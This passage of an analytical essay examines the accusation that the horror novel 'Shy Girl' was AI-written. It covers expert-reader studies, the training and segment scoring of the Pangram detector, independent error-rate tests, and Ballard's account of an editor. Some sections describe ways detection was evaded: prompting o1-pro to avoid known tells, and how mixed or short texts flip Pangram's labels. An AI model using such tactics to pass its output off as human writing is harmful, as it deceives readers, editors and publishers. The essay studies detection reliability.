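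Four readers who didn't use LLMs for writing did little better than guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. A fifth, who edited LLM text every day, was right almost every time. The researchers recruited four more people like the fifth reader and called all five experts.

| Readers | AI articles caught | Human articles called AI | Likelihood ratio of an accusation | Chance of AI, starting from 10% |
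| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four nonexperts, first batch | 57% | 52% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Five experts, first batch (average) | 93% | 3% | 28 | 76% |
| Five experts, later batches (average) | 86% | 6% | 14 | 61% |
| Majority vote of the experts, all batches | 99% | none of 150 | about 50 or more | 85% or more |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles, an AI article that it classified as human. Its ratio is a cautious estimate, because a panel that wrongly accuses 2% of human writers could, with some luck, have accused none of these 150.

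Frequent use of ChatGPT probably isn't enough to make someone a good judge, though the study's title suggests it is. The researchers tested ten more freelancers who often used LLMs and had edited LLM text, and only four passed both qualifying tests. Those tests used articles from the first batch, which inflated the experts' scores on that batch, so the later batches are a fairer guide. Those batches were also harder, because some of their articles came from o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, and for the last batch the researchers had told it which tells to avoid.

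The experts' accuracy varied a lot. One labeled 30% of the human-written articles in the second batch as AI-written. Another identified 93% of the AI-written articles across the five batches and mislabeled only two of the 150 human-written ones.

These results make the accusation against *Shy Girl* more credible than most literary hunches, provided that the accusers resemble the experts. The editor on Reddit claimed long exposure to ChatGPT, but nobody has tested the accuracy of that user or any other prominent accuser. The experts also judged articles chosen for them, whereas accusers choose which books to accuse. Suppose 50 experienced readers, each with a false positive rate of 6%, read the same human-written novel. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will call it AI. Someone who sees only that reader's post can't tell how many of the others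 disagreed.

### What the accurate readers noticed

The experts cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in about a quarter, and originality in nearly as many. The nonexperts also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy or unusual word, whereas the experts knew particular words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The nonexperts also expected people to write more grammatically than LLMs, when the reverse is true.

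Vocabulary could also mislead the experts. When they wrongly judged human writing to be AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

The experts also paid attention to different things. One noticed the names of the people quoted, and 63% of the articles by GPT-4o included an Emily or a Sarah. Another looked at how naturally the quotations read, and a third at whether the details served a purpose. This probably explains why the group did so well, since somebody checking names won't make the same mistakes as somebody checking grammar.

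Some of the signs the experts knew apply to the novel, such as lists of three and the "it's not this, it's this" formula, but many don't. Their long list of suspicious words includes "tapestry" and "whimsy" but not "sharp", "silence" or "hum". They also expected LLMs to avoid controversial subjects and end on an uplifting note, but in *Shy Girl* the heroine kills her captor and leaves on all fours. People who can spot AI writing in magazine articles may need to learn different signs for horror.

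### Stories

There is less evidence about fiction. In a pilot, Russell and colleagues had their first five readers judge stories from a Reddit forum for writing exercises, mixed with LLM stories on the same prompts. The four nonexperts caught 62.5% of the LLM stories. The average for all five readers was 69.3%, which implies that the fifth, who later became one of the study's experts, caught about 97%. But the Reddit stories contained capital letters for shouting and "u" for "you", which the LLM hadn't been told to imitate, and these could help readers tell the two apart in a way they couldn't with an edited novel.

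Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used better fiction but asked a different question. Three LLMs and writers with master's degrees in creative writing (MFAs) each wrote up to 450 words in the style of an award-winning author. Readers then chose between a human excerpt and an AI one, both unlabeled. The readers included people with MFAs and 516 college-educated members of the public.

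The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The figures for ordinary prompting were converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| AI excerpts, and what readers judged | 28 readers with MFAs | 516 general readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompting, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Ordinary prompting, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Extra training on the author's books, quality | 58% | 70% |
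| Extra training on the author's books, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

Trained writers disliked the prose that the LLMs produced with ordinary prompting, while the public slightly preferred it. The three LLMs included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released before *Shy Girl*. A novel in their usual style might therefore have pleased many ordinary readers while irritating editors and novelists.

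The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA readers. So their overall preference for AI prose is an average of very different tastes.

The experts reversed their verdict when the LLMs had extra training on one author's complete works. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that this training removed much of the LLMs' clichéd style, at a median cost of $81 per author. Readers who rely on such signs would probably fail to recognize a novel produced this way as AI writing. If an LLM did write *Shy Girl*, the clichés suggest that it hadn't been given this training.

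Other studies also find that experts are harder to please. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compared four sets of ratings of human and AI stories. In one set, where the human author was the novelist Patricio Pron, literary critics favored the AI stories 13% of the time. In another, expert evaluators favored them 2% of the time. The critics may simply have preferred better stories, and would perhaps have been as hard on a clumsy human author, so these results don't establish that they could identify AI prose.

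### The praise for Shy Girl

Before the accusation spread, about two-thirds of the novel's Goodreads ratings were four or five stars, and some professionals praised it. The critic Rachel Meghan recommended it on NetGalley and again in the horror magazine Rue Morgue. After the Times report, Meghan wrote about the experience for Poynter, an American journalism institute. The Human2AI's *A critic gave five stars to an AI-generated novel without knowing it* (2026), a summary of that essay, reports that Meghan is "an avid AI hater" and noticed nothing while reviewing the book. Meghan blamed the backlog of review copies and critics' lack of time, and didn't conclude that AI prose is undetectable.

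Emily Hughes, who wrote the guide *Horror for Weenies*, was also embarrassed at being fooled, according to Literary Hub's *Why can't human editors identify AI?*, but she drew a different lesson, that "LLMs write like that because people write like that". Both critics seem to have accepted that the book was AI-written, so their essays describe how they changed their minds after the news rather than after rereading the book.

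The praise for the book is hardly any evidence that a person wrote it, though Ballard's defenders might cite it. The nonexperts in the experiment judged 43% of the AI articles and 48% of the human ones to be human-written. At those rates, a reader's failure to notice AI has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which would lower a 10% chance that a text is AI-written to about 9%. Those readers knew they were looking for AI. Someone reading a horror novel for fun has no reason to ask who wrote it, so that reader's failure to notice AI is even weaker evidence.

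Professional editors don't reliably catch AI writing either. The New World's *In an AI age, how can you tell if fiction is human?* pointed out that a traditionally published novel normally goes through several rounds of editing, and that nobody at Hachette seems to have caught anything. Editors have also missed AI in a case where the writer admitted using it. Literary Hub recounts that the freelancer Alex Preston used an AI tool to help draft a book review for The New York Times, whose staff noticed nothing. The Times learned of it because a reader recognized wording copied from a Guardian review of the same book, not because of the review's style.

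### How tells wear out

A sign is useful only while it is common in LLM writing and uncommon in human writing, and both can change. Scientific American compared the habits of different LLMs to idiolects, the ways of speaking particular to one person, and noted that they may shift when a company updates its model. One expert in the detection experiment caught 100% of the articles by Claude and 93% of the paraphrased ones by GPT-4o. The expert then caught only five of 30 articles by o1-pro, mistaking its contractions and slang for signs of a human author. When o1-pro was also instructed to avoid known signs of AI writing, the expert caught none.

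The other four did much better because they relied on other signs. Crude attempts to disguise AI writing can even backfire. When GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence, the experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, up from 70% for the unparaphrased articles.

Human usage also changes. Some words that ChatGPT overuses have become more common in podcasts and talks since its release, and the same may be happening in prose. If a word appeared in 10% of LLM texts and 2% of human ones, it would be five times as common in LLM texts. If the human figure then rose to 5%, the word would be only twice as common in LLM texts, even though the LLM hadn't changed.

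But fear of sounding like ChatGPT has the opposite effect. The Irish Times' *Why does the word ‘delve’ make me want to hurl my phone* (2026) complains that AI has spoiled perfectly serviceable words such as "unpack" and "landscape", and quotes the essayist Sam Kriss, who now tenses up at the word "tapestry". If cautious writers drop these words, the words become rarer in human prose and therefore stronger evidence of AI. People who kept using them would then attract more suspicion than before, including many who had never heard that the words were suspect.

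For *Shy Girl*, only habits from before its release in early 2025 count, whether an LLM's or a novelist's.

### People who sound like ChatGPT

Some people wrote like LLMs long before LLMs existed. A client once asked the Kenyan essayist Marcus Olang to rewrite a proposal "with a more human touch". In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Olang concedes that the client had noticed something real. His prose has balanced sentences, many linking phrases, groups of three, and dashes or semicolons where other people would use a full stop.

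Olang attributes these habits to school. Pupils learned to open a composition with a proverb, return to it at the end, and avoid sentence fragments. Teachers read out the best essays of earlier years as models. The pupils learned the formal English that British officials and missionaries had brought, which remained a mark of education after independence.

Olang's experience is good evidence that people can write this way. The essay's explanation of why ChatGPT does too is weaker. Olang thinks ChatGPT absorbed the style from formal books and documents, but in the study by Reinhart and colleagues, Llama 3 picked up much of the style only in later training, after it had been trained on such books. Some people suspect that the style came from African workers hired by AI companies. The Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* cautions that the Kenyan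 workers in a well-known Time investigation labeled harmful material for a safety system, which wouldn't have taught ChatGPT its grammar.

The same sign can be stronger evidence of AI writing for one author than for another. Formal connectives, for example, might be ten times as common in LLM prose as in an American's emails, but no more common in LLM prose than in a Kenyan graduate's emails. An editor who applies the American ratio to everyone will wrongly accuse Kenyans far more often than Americans. The Pan African Review gives the example of Nigerians in the United States, who may keep writing "whilst" and "kindly" and whose English may seem too formal to an American editor.

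Ballard is American, and *Shy Girl* has little of the essay-like structure that Olang describes. The human writing most easily confused with the novel's prose is by amateur poets and lyrical self-published novelists.

### Suspicion and proof

In his Irish Times column about the affair, *Sheer prevalence of AI prose* (2026), Mark O'Connell argues that there is now so much AI prose that it produces a new and extreme kind of suspicion. This suspicion is partly rational. If LLMs had written half of the 1,000 imaginary novels instead of a tenth, a single stretching silence would mean a 74% chance that a novel was AI-written, rather than 24%. The same sentence would then make a human novelist in the pool seem three times as likely to have used AI, because of what other people had published.

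O'Connell blamed Ballard less than deeper problems in publishing and in the culture. The column also shows how a belief can spread to people who haven't seen the evidence for it. O'Connell credited the frankie's shelf video with setting out "an abundance of evidence" in impressive detail, but admitted to not having watched it because it is so long.

By September 2026, *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) was describing amateurs who hunt for AI prose. In *What do we do when dystopian technology tropes become the norm?*, O'Mahony wrote that wild accusations can make the online writing community feel like Salem. A friend of O'Mahony's who had read *Shy Girl* expected people to write less experimental fiction. That is plausible, since a strange metaphor can now draw more suspicion than a dull one.

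A week after Hachette dropped the book, the publishing researcher Rachel Noorda asked in Publishers Weekly how authors who haven't used AI will prove the "humanness" of their writing once such accusations become common. She expected that some of the accused would be innocent. Several authors have since had to try to prove that they wrote their work themselves.

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, had won a book deal worth more than $2 million for a crime novel when an editor accused him of using AI for parts of it, according to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). Falade denied this and said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. His agents withdrew the novel anyway. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that they said his account had changed in some respects and they could no longer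 substantiate it. The article stresses that nobody established that a machine wrote the book.

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent in November over allegations that she had used AI to write a novel about wild horses. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she denies using AI and says drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote it. In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt posted on Substack, the agent wrote that she had seen eleven drafts and a notebook of plot and character plans, but that there was still "a significant question-mark" over the novel.

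The Quebec novelist Thélyson Orélien began compiling a record of how he wrote *C'était ça ou mourir* and then stopped. *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (Glorieux, 2026) reported on October 17 that his publisher, Boréal, would have preferred definitive answers but accepted the decision. Five days later, Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien, saying it had confirmation of AI use (Chauvin, 2026, *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*). RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported the same day that Orélien still maintained he had written the book himself.

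The same reasoning applies to an author's defense. Eleven drafts are good evidence that a person wrote a book only if people who use LLMs rarely have that many, and someone who asks a program for a chapter and keeps revising it will have plenty. An LLM can also turn a finished chapter into a rough early draft on request. A lack of drafts doesn't prove much either, since many novelists overwrite each draft with the next.

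The Pan African Review argues that a fair inquiry should look at drafts, document histories, research files and correspondence, and should distinguish spellchecking or brainstorming from generating whole chapters. A document history is probably the most useful of these. One that shows sentences being typed a few words at a time, with false starts and revisions over several months, is difficult to fake, although a patient person could still retype an LLM's output. But the history exists only if the author was using software that records it, usually long before anyone asked to see it.

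## What the detection software measured

Pangram's score of 78% for *Shy Girl* is based only on the book's text, not on drafts or document history. The score's value as evidence therefore depends on how the software calculates the percentage and how often it mistakes human-written fiction for AI writing.

### From training examples to a percentage

Pangram's developers start with texts they know people wrote. They then have LLMs write a "mirror" of each one, according to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), which the company's founder Max Spero co-wrote. A mirror is a new text on the same subject and of about the same length. *DAMAGE* (2025), a later paper that uses the same method, gives example prompts. For a business review, the prompt includes the star rating, the business's name and the word count. For a student essay, the LLM first suggests a title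 for the original and then writes a new essay under that title.

The pairs keep the software from learning to tell human and AI texts apart by genre or subject. If the human examples were mostly novels and the AI examples mostly business emails, a program could get nearly every answer right by recognizing emails. When both texts are three-star reviews of the same café, most of the differences between them are in the writing.

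A classifier learns from these pairs. It is a neural network of the same general type as an LLM, but it scores a passage instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts it until AI passages get high scores and human passages get low ones. The first version learns from about a million examples and soon stops improving, probably because most texts are easy to classify.

The developers then run that version on a much larger pool of human writing and collect the texts that it wrongly labels as AI. They add these texts and their LLM mirrors to the training examples and train the classifier again. This avoids paying for tens of millions of mirrors, most of which would not improve the classifier. It also concentrates the training on the human writing that looks most like an LLM's.

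*How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), an explanation on the company's website, describes detection as a kind of author identification, with ChatGPT as an author whose habits come from being trained to give clear and helpful answers. The comparison is a little misleading, because identifying the author of *Shy Girl* would mean comparing it with Ballard's other writing, while Pangram's classifier can only sort a passage as more like its human examples or more like its AI ones.

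Pangram scores a book by splitting the text into segments and classifying each one. The score is the percentage of the text in segments labeled AI. Pangram says that a score of 30% for a ten-page paper probably means about three pages look like an LLM's work. A Pangram founder, commenting on a critical essay in 2026, said that version 3.3 uses segments of roughly 150 to 350 words. The version that scored *Shy Girl* in January may have used a different size.

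Suppose the novel has 60,000 words and the segments average 250. A score of 78.4% would mean that the software labeled about 188 of the 240 segments as AI and the other 52 as human. The percentage isn't the chance that an LLM wrote the book, because Pangram reports its confidence separately. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, found that many people take "100% AI" to mean that the company is completely sure.

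Spero told The New York Times that he was very confident the book was "largely A.I. generated, or very heavily A.I. assisted". This statement was less specific than the number, and "very heavily A.I. assisted" could describe a book that a person wrote a first version of.

### Three tests of the novel

The detection evidence came from three tests, two of which used the same software, though people often write as if it all came from one scan or from several independent laboratories.

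| Who arranged it | Text | Software | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spero, January 2026 | PDF of the whole book, edition not stated | Pangram | 78% |
| McIlroy, probably February 2026 | Wildfire edition, converted to a Word file | Pangram and two other services | 78.4% from Pangram, and the others agreed |
| The New York Times, by mid-March 2026 | Passages from the novel | Several tools | Patterns typical of AI writing |

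SHuSH reported the exact score for McIlroy's copy. Running the same classifier on another copy is a good way to check for a problem with Spero's file, but it can't reveal a fault in the classifier, because that fault would produce the same error both times.

The two other services are more useful for that, but SHuSH gives neither their names nor their scores. Their agreement would mean more if they worked differently from Pangram, because a classifier trained on similar examples might make the same mistake. GPTZero, for example, relies partly on how surprising each word is, and strange metaphors ought to make a text look more human by that measure. If GPTZero still flagged the novel, the result would be hard to explain as a quirk of Pangram's training.

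The Times's test is the hardest to interpret. The patterns that The Week quoted from it, such as gaps in logic, are odd things for a detector to find. Pangram returns a percentage and highlights passages, but doesn't evaluate the plot. Either the reporters noticed these patterns themselves, or one of the tools was a chatbot that they asked for an opinion. The choice of passages also matters. If the reporters tested the pages that readers had complained about most, we could infer little about the rest of the book from a high score.

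According to one essay about the affair, Hachette ran the novel through three detectors. This is probably a confused account of McIlroy's test, which used three. The Times report that SHuSH quotes says only that the company reviewed the text. Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, doesn't believe any of the five biggest publishers widely uses detectors on manuscripts. But Hachette could have made an exception for a book that a million people had heard was AI-generated.

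### The pirated copy

A newsletter noticed a web address in Spero's file that belongs to OceanofPDF, a site that distributes pirated books. The address appeared repeatedly in the flagged passages. James Taranto, an editor at The Wall Street Journal, repeated the finding in an April column and suggested that Ballard might be able to sue for copyright infringement.

The essay that reported this has a different score in its title, 91 percent human. Another detector, Originality.ai, gave that score to a poem the essay's author had written at nineteen, not to the novel.

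The essay also argued that the tested text was neither Ballard's manuscript nor the version that Hachette had edited. The address doesn't establish that, because pirated e-books are often exact copies of the publisher's file with a line or two added, and Wildfire's edition had been on sale for more than two months when Spero ran the test. Ballard's own edition had gone off sale earlier, though old copies could still have been circulating.

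The matching scores are weak evidence that Spero also had the Wildfire text. If Spero instead tested the self-published book, and it scored between 77.5% and 78.5%, the bonus chapter and "Harold" would have to score between about 77% and 87% to bring Wildfire's edition to 78.4%, assuming they make up a tenth of it. That would be quite a coincidence if somebody had produced the new material differently, but not if the whole book was produced the same way.

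Flaws in a pirated copy probably don't explain most of Spero's 78% score. Even if the site's address appeared on each of 350 pages, it would make up only about 0.6% of the words. Scanning a printed book can introduce misspellings and broken lines, but LLMs spell almost perfectly, so such errors seem more likely to make a text look human, though this is a guess about how the classifier treats damaged text. McIlroy's copy is better evidence. It apparently came from a different source and was converted differently, yet it scored within a percentage point of Spero's. If stray addresses or bad scanning had produced most of Spero's score, McIlroy's should have been much lower.

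The piracy probably made little difference to the detection score, though it may matter legally and is embarrassing for a company that says it protects writers.

### How often Pangram is wrong about fiction

Pangram published its method and error rates in a technical report in February 2024, although some commentary on the affair assumed that nobody had published either. An independent test followed in August 2025, five months before Spero scanned the novel.

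*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older free detector. Jabarian and Imas, both University of Chicago researchers, declared no financial ties to the companies. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from novels, and had four LLMs, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram labeled none of the human passages as AI and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the LLM.

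Epoch AI, a research group, ran a newer test in June 2026, using 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022. The passages came from 99 well-known writers, five from each, and were divided equally among fiction, blogs and scientific papers. The researchers showed three LLMs five passages by each writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. For comparison, they also gave each LLM a plain request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

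The table gives results for fiction only. Jabarian and Imas's figures use the threshold that worked best for each detector on novels, which makes all the detectors look slightly better than they are. Their figures for missed AI text are averages across the four LLMs.

| Fiction tested | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human novels wrongly flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
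| Human fiction wrongly flagged (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| AI novels missed (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| AI fiction from a plain request missed (Epoch AI) | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| AI fiction imitating an author missed (Epoch AI) | 1% | 2% | 5% |

When Epoch asked LLMs to imitate a writer, Pangram missed one of the 99 fiction passages and 25% of the scientific ones. Pangram would therefore probably have detected fiction that ChatGPT wrote in the style of a horror novelist, at least if Epoch's result applies to older LLMs.

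Zero errors in 1,000 excerpts is compatible with a true false positive rate (the share of human texts that the software wrongly flags) of up to about 0.3%. A bigger problem is that the novels Jabarian and Imas chose came from Project Gutenberg, a free library made up mainly of books old enough to be out of copyright. A standard formula for reading difficulty put the human excerpts at grade 45, compared with 8 to 10 for the AI versions, because some of the old texts had no full stops and the formula treated a whole excerpt as one sentence. It is fairly easy to tell such a text from a modern chatbot's.

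Originality.ai flagged 0.25% of the old novels but 10% of Epoch's fiction. Epoch may have used a different version of the software, but modern fiction is probably also harder to classify. Pangram's score of zero on Epoch's stories is therefore more relevant to *Shy Girl* than its score of zero on the novels, even though there were far fewer stories.

There is less information about amateur fiction. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, VeryFinePrint (2026), who runs a small online community for romance readers, tested a large number of stories from Royal Road, a site where people post serial novels. Pangram detected no AI in those from before ChatGPT. These stories are closer to self-published horror than anything in the academic tests. VeryFinePrint also warned that a classifier may have been trained on old texts and memorized their labels. Its results on old stories would then overstate its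 accuracy on new ones.

### Chance errors and a misread style

Random mistakes can't explain a score of 78%. Pangram puts its false positive rate at about one in 10,000. If the true rate for segments of horror novels were a hundred times higher, or 1%, a human-written book with 240 segments would have an average of two or three segments wrongly labeled as AI. Even at the 10% rate that Originality.ai had on Epoch's fiction, the average would be 24. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting 188, or 78%, would be negligible.

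Pangram's errors on different pages aren't independent, because one person's style runs through the whole book. If Ballard naturally writes in a way that Pangram mistakes for an LLM's, it would repeat the mistake on page after page, and testing more pages wouldn't help. Judging the result therefore requires knowing how many human novelists have a style that Pangram would misread for most of a book.

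Epoch's design suits this question because it tested five passages by each writer. Its researchers warned that passages by one writer aren't fully independent, which weakens a count of wrong passages but matters much less when looking for misread writers. If Pangram misread 78% of a writer's passages, the chance that it would clear all five would be about one in 2,000. It cleared all five for each of the 33 fiction writers, so almost certainly none of them is misread that often.

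A sample of 33 writers is small, however. If Pangram misread the style of 9% of published fiction writers, a sample that size would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The true figure is probably far lower, and the Royal Road stories also suggest this. But Epoch's writers were well-known authors, and nobody seems to have tested Pangram on lyrical, overwritten, self-published novelists.

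The training method should reduce the problem. The developers search their pool of human writing for texts that the classifier mislabels as AI, then train it on them. If it regularly mislabels a style, the search should find many examples. This works only for kinds of writing in the pool. Recent self-published horror is harder to collect in bulk than old novels, reviews or student essays, because it is under copyright and mostly behind a paywall.

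An article in The Pan African Review argued that AI detectors are biased against African writers, who learn to write careful, grammatical English. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, describes a test of this claim by the blogger Cremieux. If Pangram had this bias, it should have flagged many of the magazine's older articles. It flagged none of 150 from before 2024, and the share it flagged rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. Pangram also flagged the article that made the argument, which Whitcomb takes as a sign that an LLM wrote it. Using that flag to defend the detector is circular, but the results for the older articles are good evidence that formal English alone doesn't trigger it.

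Some anecdotes suggest that detectors can mistake human writing for AI writing. Encarnacao describes two serial novelists whose work was rated 100% AI, although readers had followed them chapter by chapter and, in one case, knew the writer's habitual errors. Encarnacao concedes that this cannot prove they never used an LLM. It is also unclear whether Pangram gave the ratings, and Epoch's results show how much the choice of detector matters.

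deBoer has a stronger example because there is no doubt about who wrote it. After about fifteen minutes of trying, deBoer produced a hundred words about free school lunches that Pangram labeled 100% AI with high confidence. deBoer avoided the best-known tells, such as "delve" and "It's not X, it's Y". Pangram's founder replied that people can fool any classifier on purpose, just as anyone can alarm an airport scanner by packing a gun-shaped object. deBoer had anticipated this reply, and argued that some people must write that way without trying.

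A person can write a paragraph that Pangram misreads, so the software responds to features of the prose, not to authorship. But deBoer was writing only a hundred words and used the detector's verdict as a guide. A human author of *Shy Girl* would have had to set it off about 188 times by accident, and no writer identified in the tests so far sets it off that constantly.

Scanning Ballard's writing from before ChatGPT would also help. If Pangram labeled most of it as AI, its score for the novel would be nearly worthless. If Pangram labeled none of it as AI, it would be unlikely to have mistaken Ballard's own style for AI in the novel, unless her style had changed a great deal in between.

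A score of 78%, with 52 segments labeled human, is surprisingly low for a novel written entirely by an LLM. Pangram missed none of the 4,000 AI-written novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's study. Even if it missed 1% of the segments in a real book, it should label only two or three human in an unedited LLM draft of this length. The score fits better with a text that both a person and an LLM worked on, though it leaves open which of them came first. The same split could also occur if Pangram mistook Ballard's ornate passages for AI writing and labeled the plain ones human. Somebody could check this against Spero's report, which shows the passages that Pangram flagged.

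### Verdicts that depend on the surrounding text

The tests by Epoch and by Jabarian and Imas used passages written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. Neither measured whether Pangram correctly estimates the percentage of AI writing in a mixed text, which is the kind of estimate it gave for *Shy Girl*.

deBoer's experiments suggest that it often doesn't. The essay began when somebody accused deBoer of using AI for part of an old post. Pangram labeled the section in question, of about 300 words, 100% AI with high confidence. It labeled the whole post, of about 5,000 words, 100% human with high confidence. When deBoer broke the suspect section into smaller pieces, it labeled those human too.

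In another trial, deBoer added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 words from a 2017 piece. The result was 23% AI, but Pangram rated it 100% AI. In dozens of attempts, deBoer never got a mixed result. *Does AI Detection Make Things Better When It's This Flawed?* reports something similar with the Pangram detector that Substack offers its readers. The writer added a few AI paragraphs to a short human-written article, and the detector still rated it 100% human. The rating changed to 100% AI when the writer replaced those paragraphs with a single AI paragraph at the end.

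The founder's reply explains much of this. A 310-word text fits into one segment, and the software has to label the whole segment either AI or human. Taking 300 words out of a longer essay also changes the segment boundaries, so the suspect sentences may be grouped with different ones. The founder agreed that this wasn't ideal, promised an improved version, and said that a result for 5,000 words is much stronger evidence than one for a paragraph.

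*Shy Girl* has enough segments to get a mixed score overall, but each segment still gets a single label. In deBoer's example, AI-written words made up 23% of a passage, and that was enough to get the whole passage labeled AI. If every flagged segment of the novel were like that, an LLM would have written only about 18% of the book (23% of 78%). This is an extreme case, not an estimate, and the segments labeled human could also contain some AI sentences. But "78% of the text is AI-generated" is more precise than the method allows. It would be accurate to say that about 78% of the segments looked more like AI than human writing.

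Context probably had little effect on the total. Spero's PDF contained stray web addresses and McIlroy's Word file presumably didn't, so the software probably divided the two texts in different places. The two totals were still close, though they could easily have differed by several points if moving the boundaries changed many labels. Individual passages may still have switched labels, so the highlighting of a paragraph in Spero's report is weaker evidence about that paragraph than the total is about the book.

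### The Wall Street Journal's criticism

Taranto's column attacked Pangram's reliability directly. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, quotes the main experiment. Researchers at the University of Maryland, working with four Pangram employees, had scanned about 250,000 newspaper articles, and their published database marked three of the Journal's opinion pieces as wholly or partly AI-written. Taranto put the same three through Pangram's website:

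| Opinion piece | Researchers' database | Taranto's scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Mixed | 100% human |
| B | AI | 44% AI, 56% human |
| C | Mixed | 100% AI |

None of the three verdicts matched. Taranto thought this was enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram. One of the three writers said they don't use AI at all, another said they check grammar with ChatGPT but don't paste its wording back, and the third said they had sometimes pasted in AI-edited text.

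The study's lead author, Jenna Russell, who also led the experiment with expert readers, told Taranto that the researchers report overall trends and accuse nobody. Taranto answered that Russell and Spero had both pointed to individual cases on social media. His complaint about their conduct is fair, but it doesn't explain why the results differed. The company may have updated the software between the scans, which Epoch warns that detector makers can do without notice. The researchers may also have scanned slightly different copies, with a headline or caption that moved the boundaries between segments. One changed label moves the score by 25 points or more in an article of three or four segments, but by less than half a point in a book of 240.

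Requarth at first endorsed Taranto's criticism and argued that detectors were useful only for studying large groups of texts. After arguing with Spero online, Requarth went back to the research and interviewed independent computer scientists. On April 17, Requarth added a correction saying Pangram is quite accurate on text that an LLM generated in full, even when the text is short. Requarth still thinks the companies play down errors in real use, and still objects to Spero's public accusations.

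### Pangram's interest in the result

Requarth objects to those accusations partly because Pangram gains financially when publishers fear buying the next *Shy Girl* and when authors pay to check that their own writing won't set off the detector. deBoer had to buy a license to investigate the accusation. According to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), by August 2026 the company had deals with Substack and with PubShield, which scans manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism, and a venture capital firm had raised nine million dollars for it. Spero complained to CJR that people distrust Pangram because a dozen earlier detectors were bad.

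The company's technical report is more cautious than its founder's posts. Requarth quotes its ethics section, which strongly discourages using the classifier as "a sole arbiter" in cases of suspected plagiarism, because every detector sometimes flags human writing as AI-generated. Two years later, Spero was posting scans of named journalists' articles and calling them "receipts".

This interest is a good reason to rely on the independent tests, whose results were nearly as favorable, rather than the company's own figure of one in 10,000. It is a weaker reason to distrust the score for *Shy Girl*, because anyone with the book and a license can repeat the scan.

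Spero picked *Shy Girl* because readers had already accused it, not because it stood out in a scan of thousands of novels. Publishing only the most damning score from such a scan could mislead people, even if it was reported accurately, because a scan that large would probably include a rare false positive. Requarth cites a similar calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. If a detector has a false positive rate of one in 10,000 and each student produces 500 to 1,000 pieces of work, 5% to 10% of students would be falsely accused at some point in college. But readers' suspicions and a detector's score can still share a cause. If ornate human prose can cause both, the readers would have directed Spero to the kind of book on which Pangram is most likely to fail.

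## Whether an editor could have put the signs there

Ballard accepts that an LLM may have reworded parts of *Shy Girl*, but says someone else used it. A detector can't show who typed the prompts.

### The comment and the email

Ballard gave a longer account in a comment under the frankie's shelf video, and The Daily Dot reproduced the comment in full. She wrote that she couldn't afford a professional editor or formatter and was working on a broken laptop. According to her, someone in her writing group offered to help and promised to be thorough. This person changed a lot of the wording and encouraged her to be more poetic, since poetry was her background, and she listened. Ballard "only later realized" that the editor may have put parts of the book through an AI tool. She admitted that she should have made one last careful pass before publishing.

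Ballard gave the other version in an email to The New York Times in March 2026. According to the newspaper's report, which Michel quotes, she said that "an acquaintance she hired" to edit the self-published edition had used AI. The Washington Times adds that this happened without her knowledge. Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use* quotes the email, in which Ballard wrote that her mental health was at an "all time low" and that her name was ruined "for something I didn't even personally do".

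The comment describes a favor from a member of a writing group, while the email, as the Times paraphrased it, describes somebody Ballard hired. Both could be true, since a friend can offer to help and still charge a fee. "Hired" may also be the reporter's word. If Ballard paid, there is probably a record.

Ballard's claim about AI also became firmer. In January she said the editor "may have" used it on parts of the book, and by March she said the editor had used it. She hasn't said what she learned in between, or how.

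Some retellings have changed Ballard's account. Foster says the editor ran "large parts" of the text through an AI tool, but Ballard's word was "parts". Michel says Ballard claimed she had no time for a final pass, but in her comment Ballard mentions money and a broken laptop, not time.

The comment's advice to be more poetic could also explain the ornate prose without AI. If Ballard followed it, she may have added some of the similes herself while revising, and the editor may have added others.

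### What the account predicts

If an editor introduced the signs, they should be rare in whatever that editor didn't touch. The table compares this with two rival explanations.

| What to examine | If the editor used AI | If Ballard used AI | If this is Ballard's natural style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
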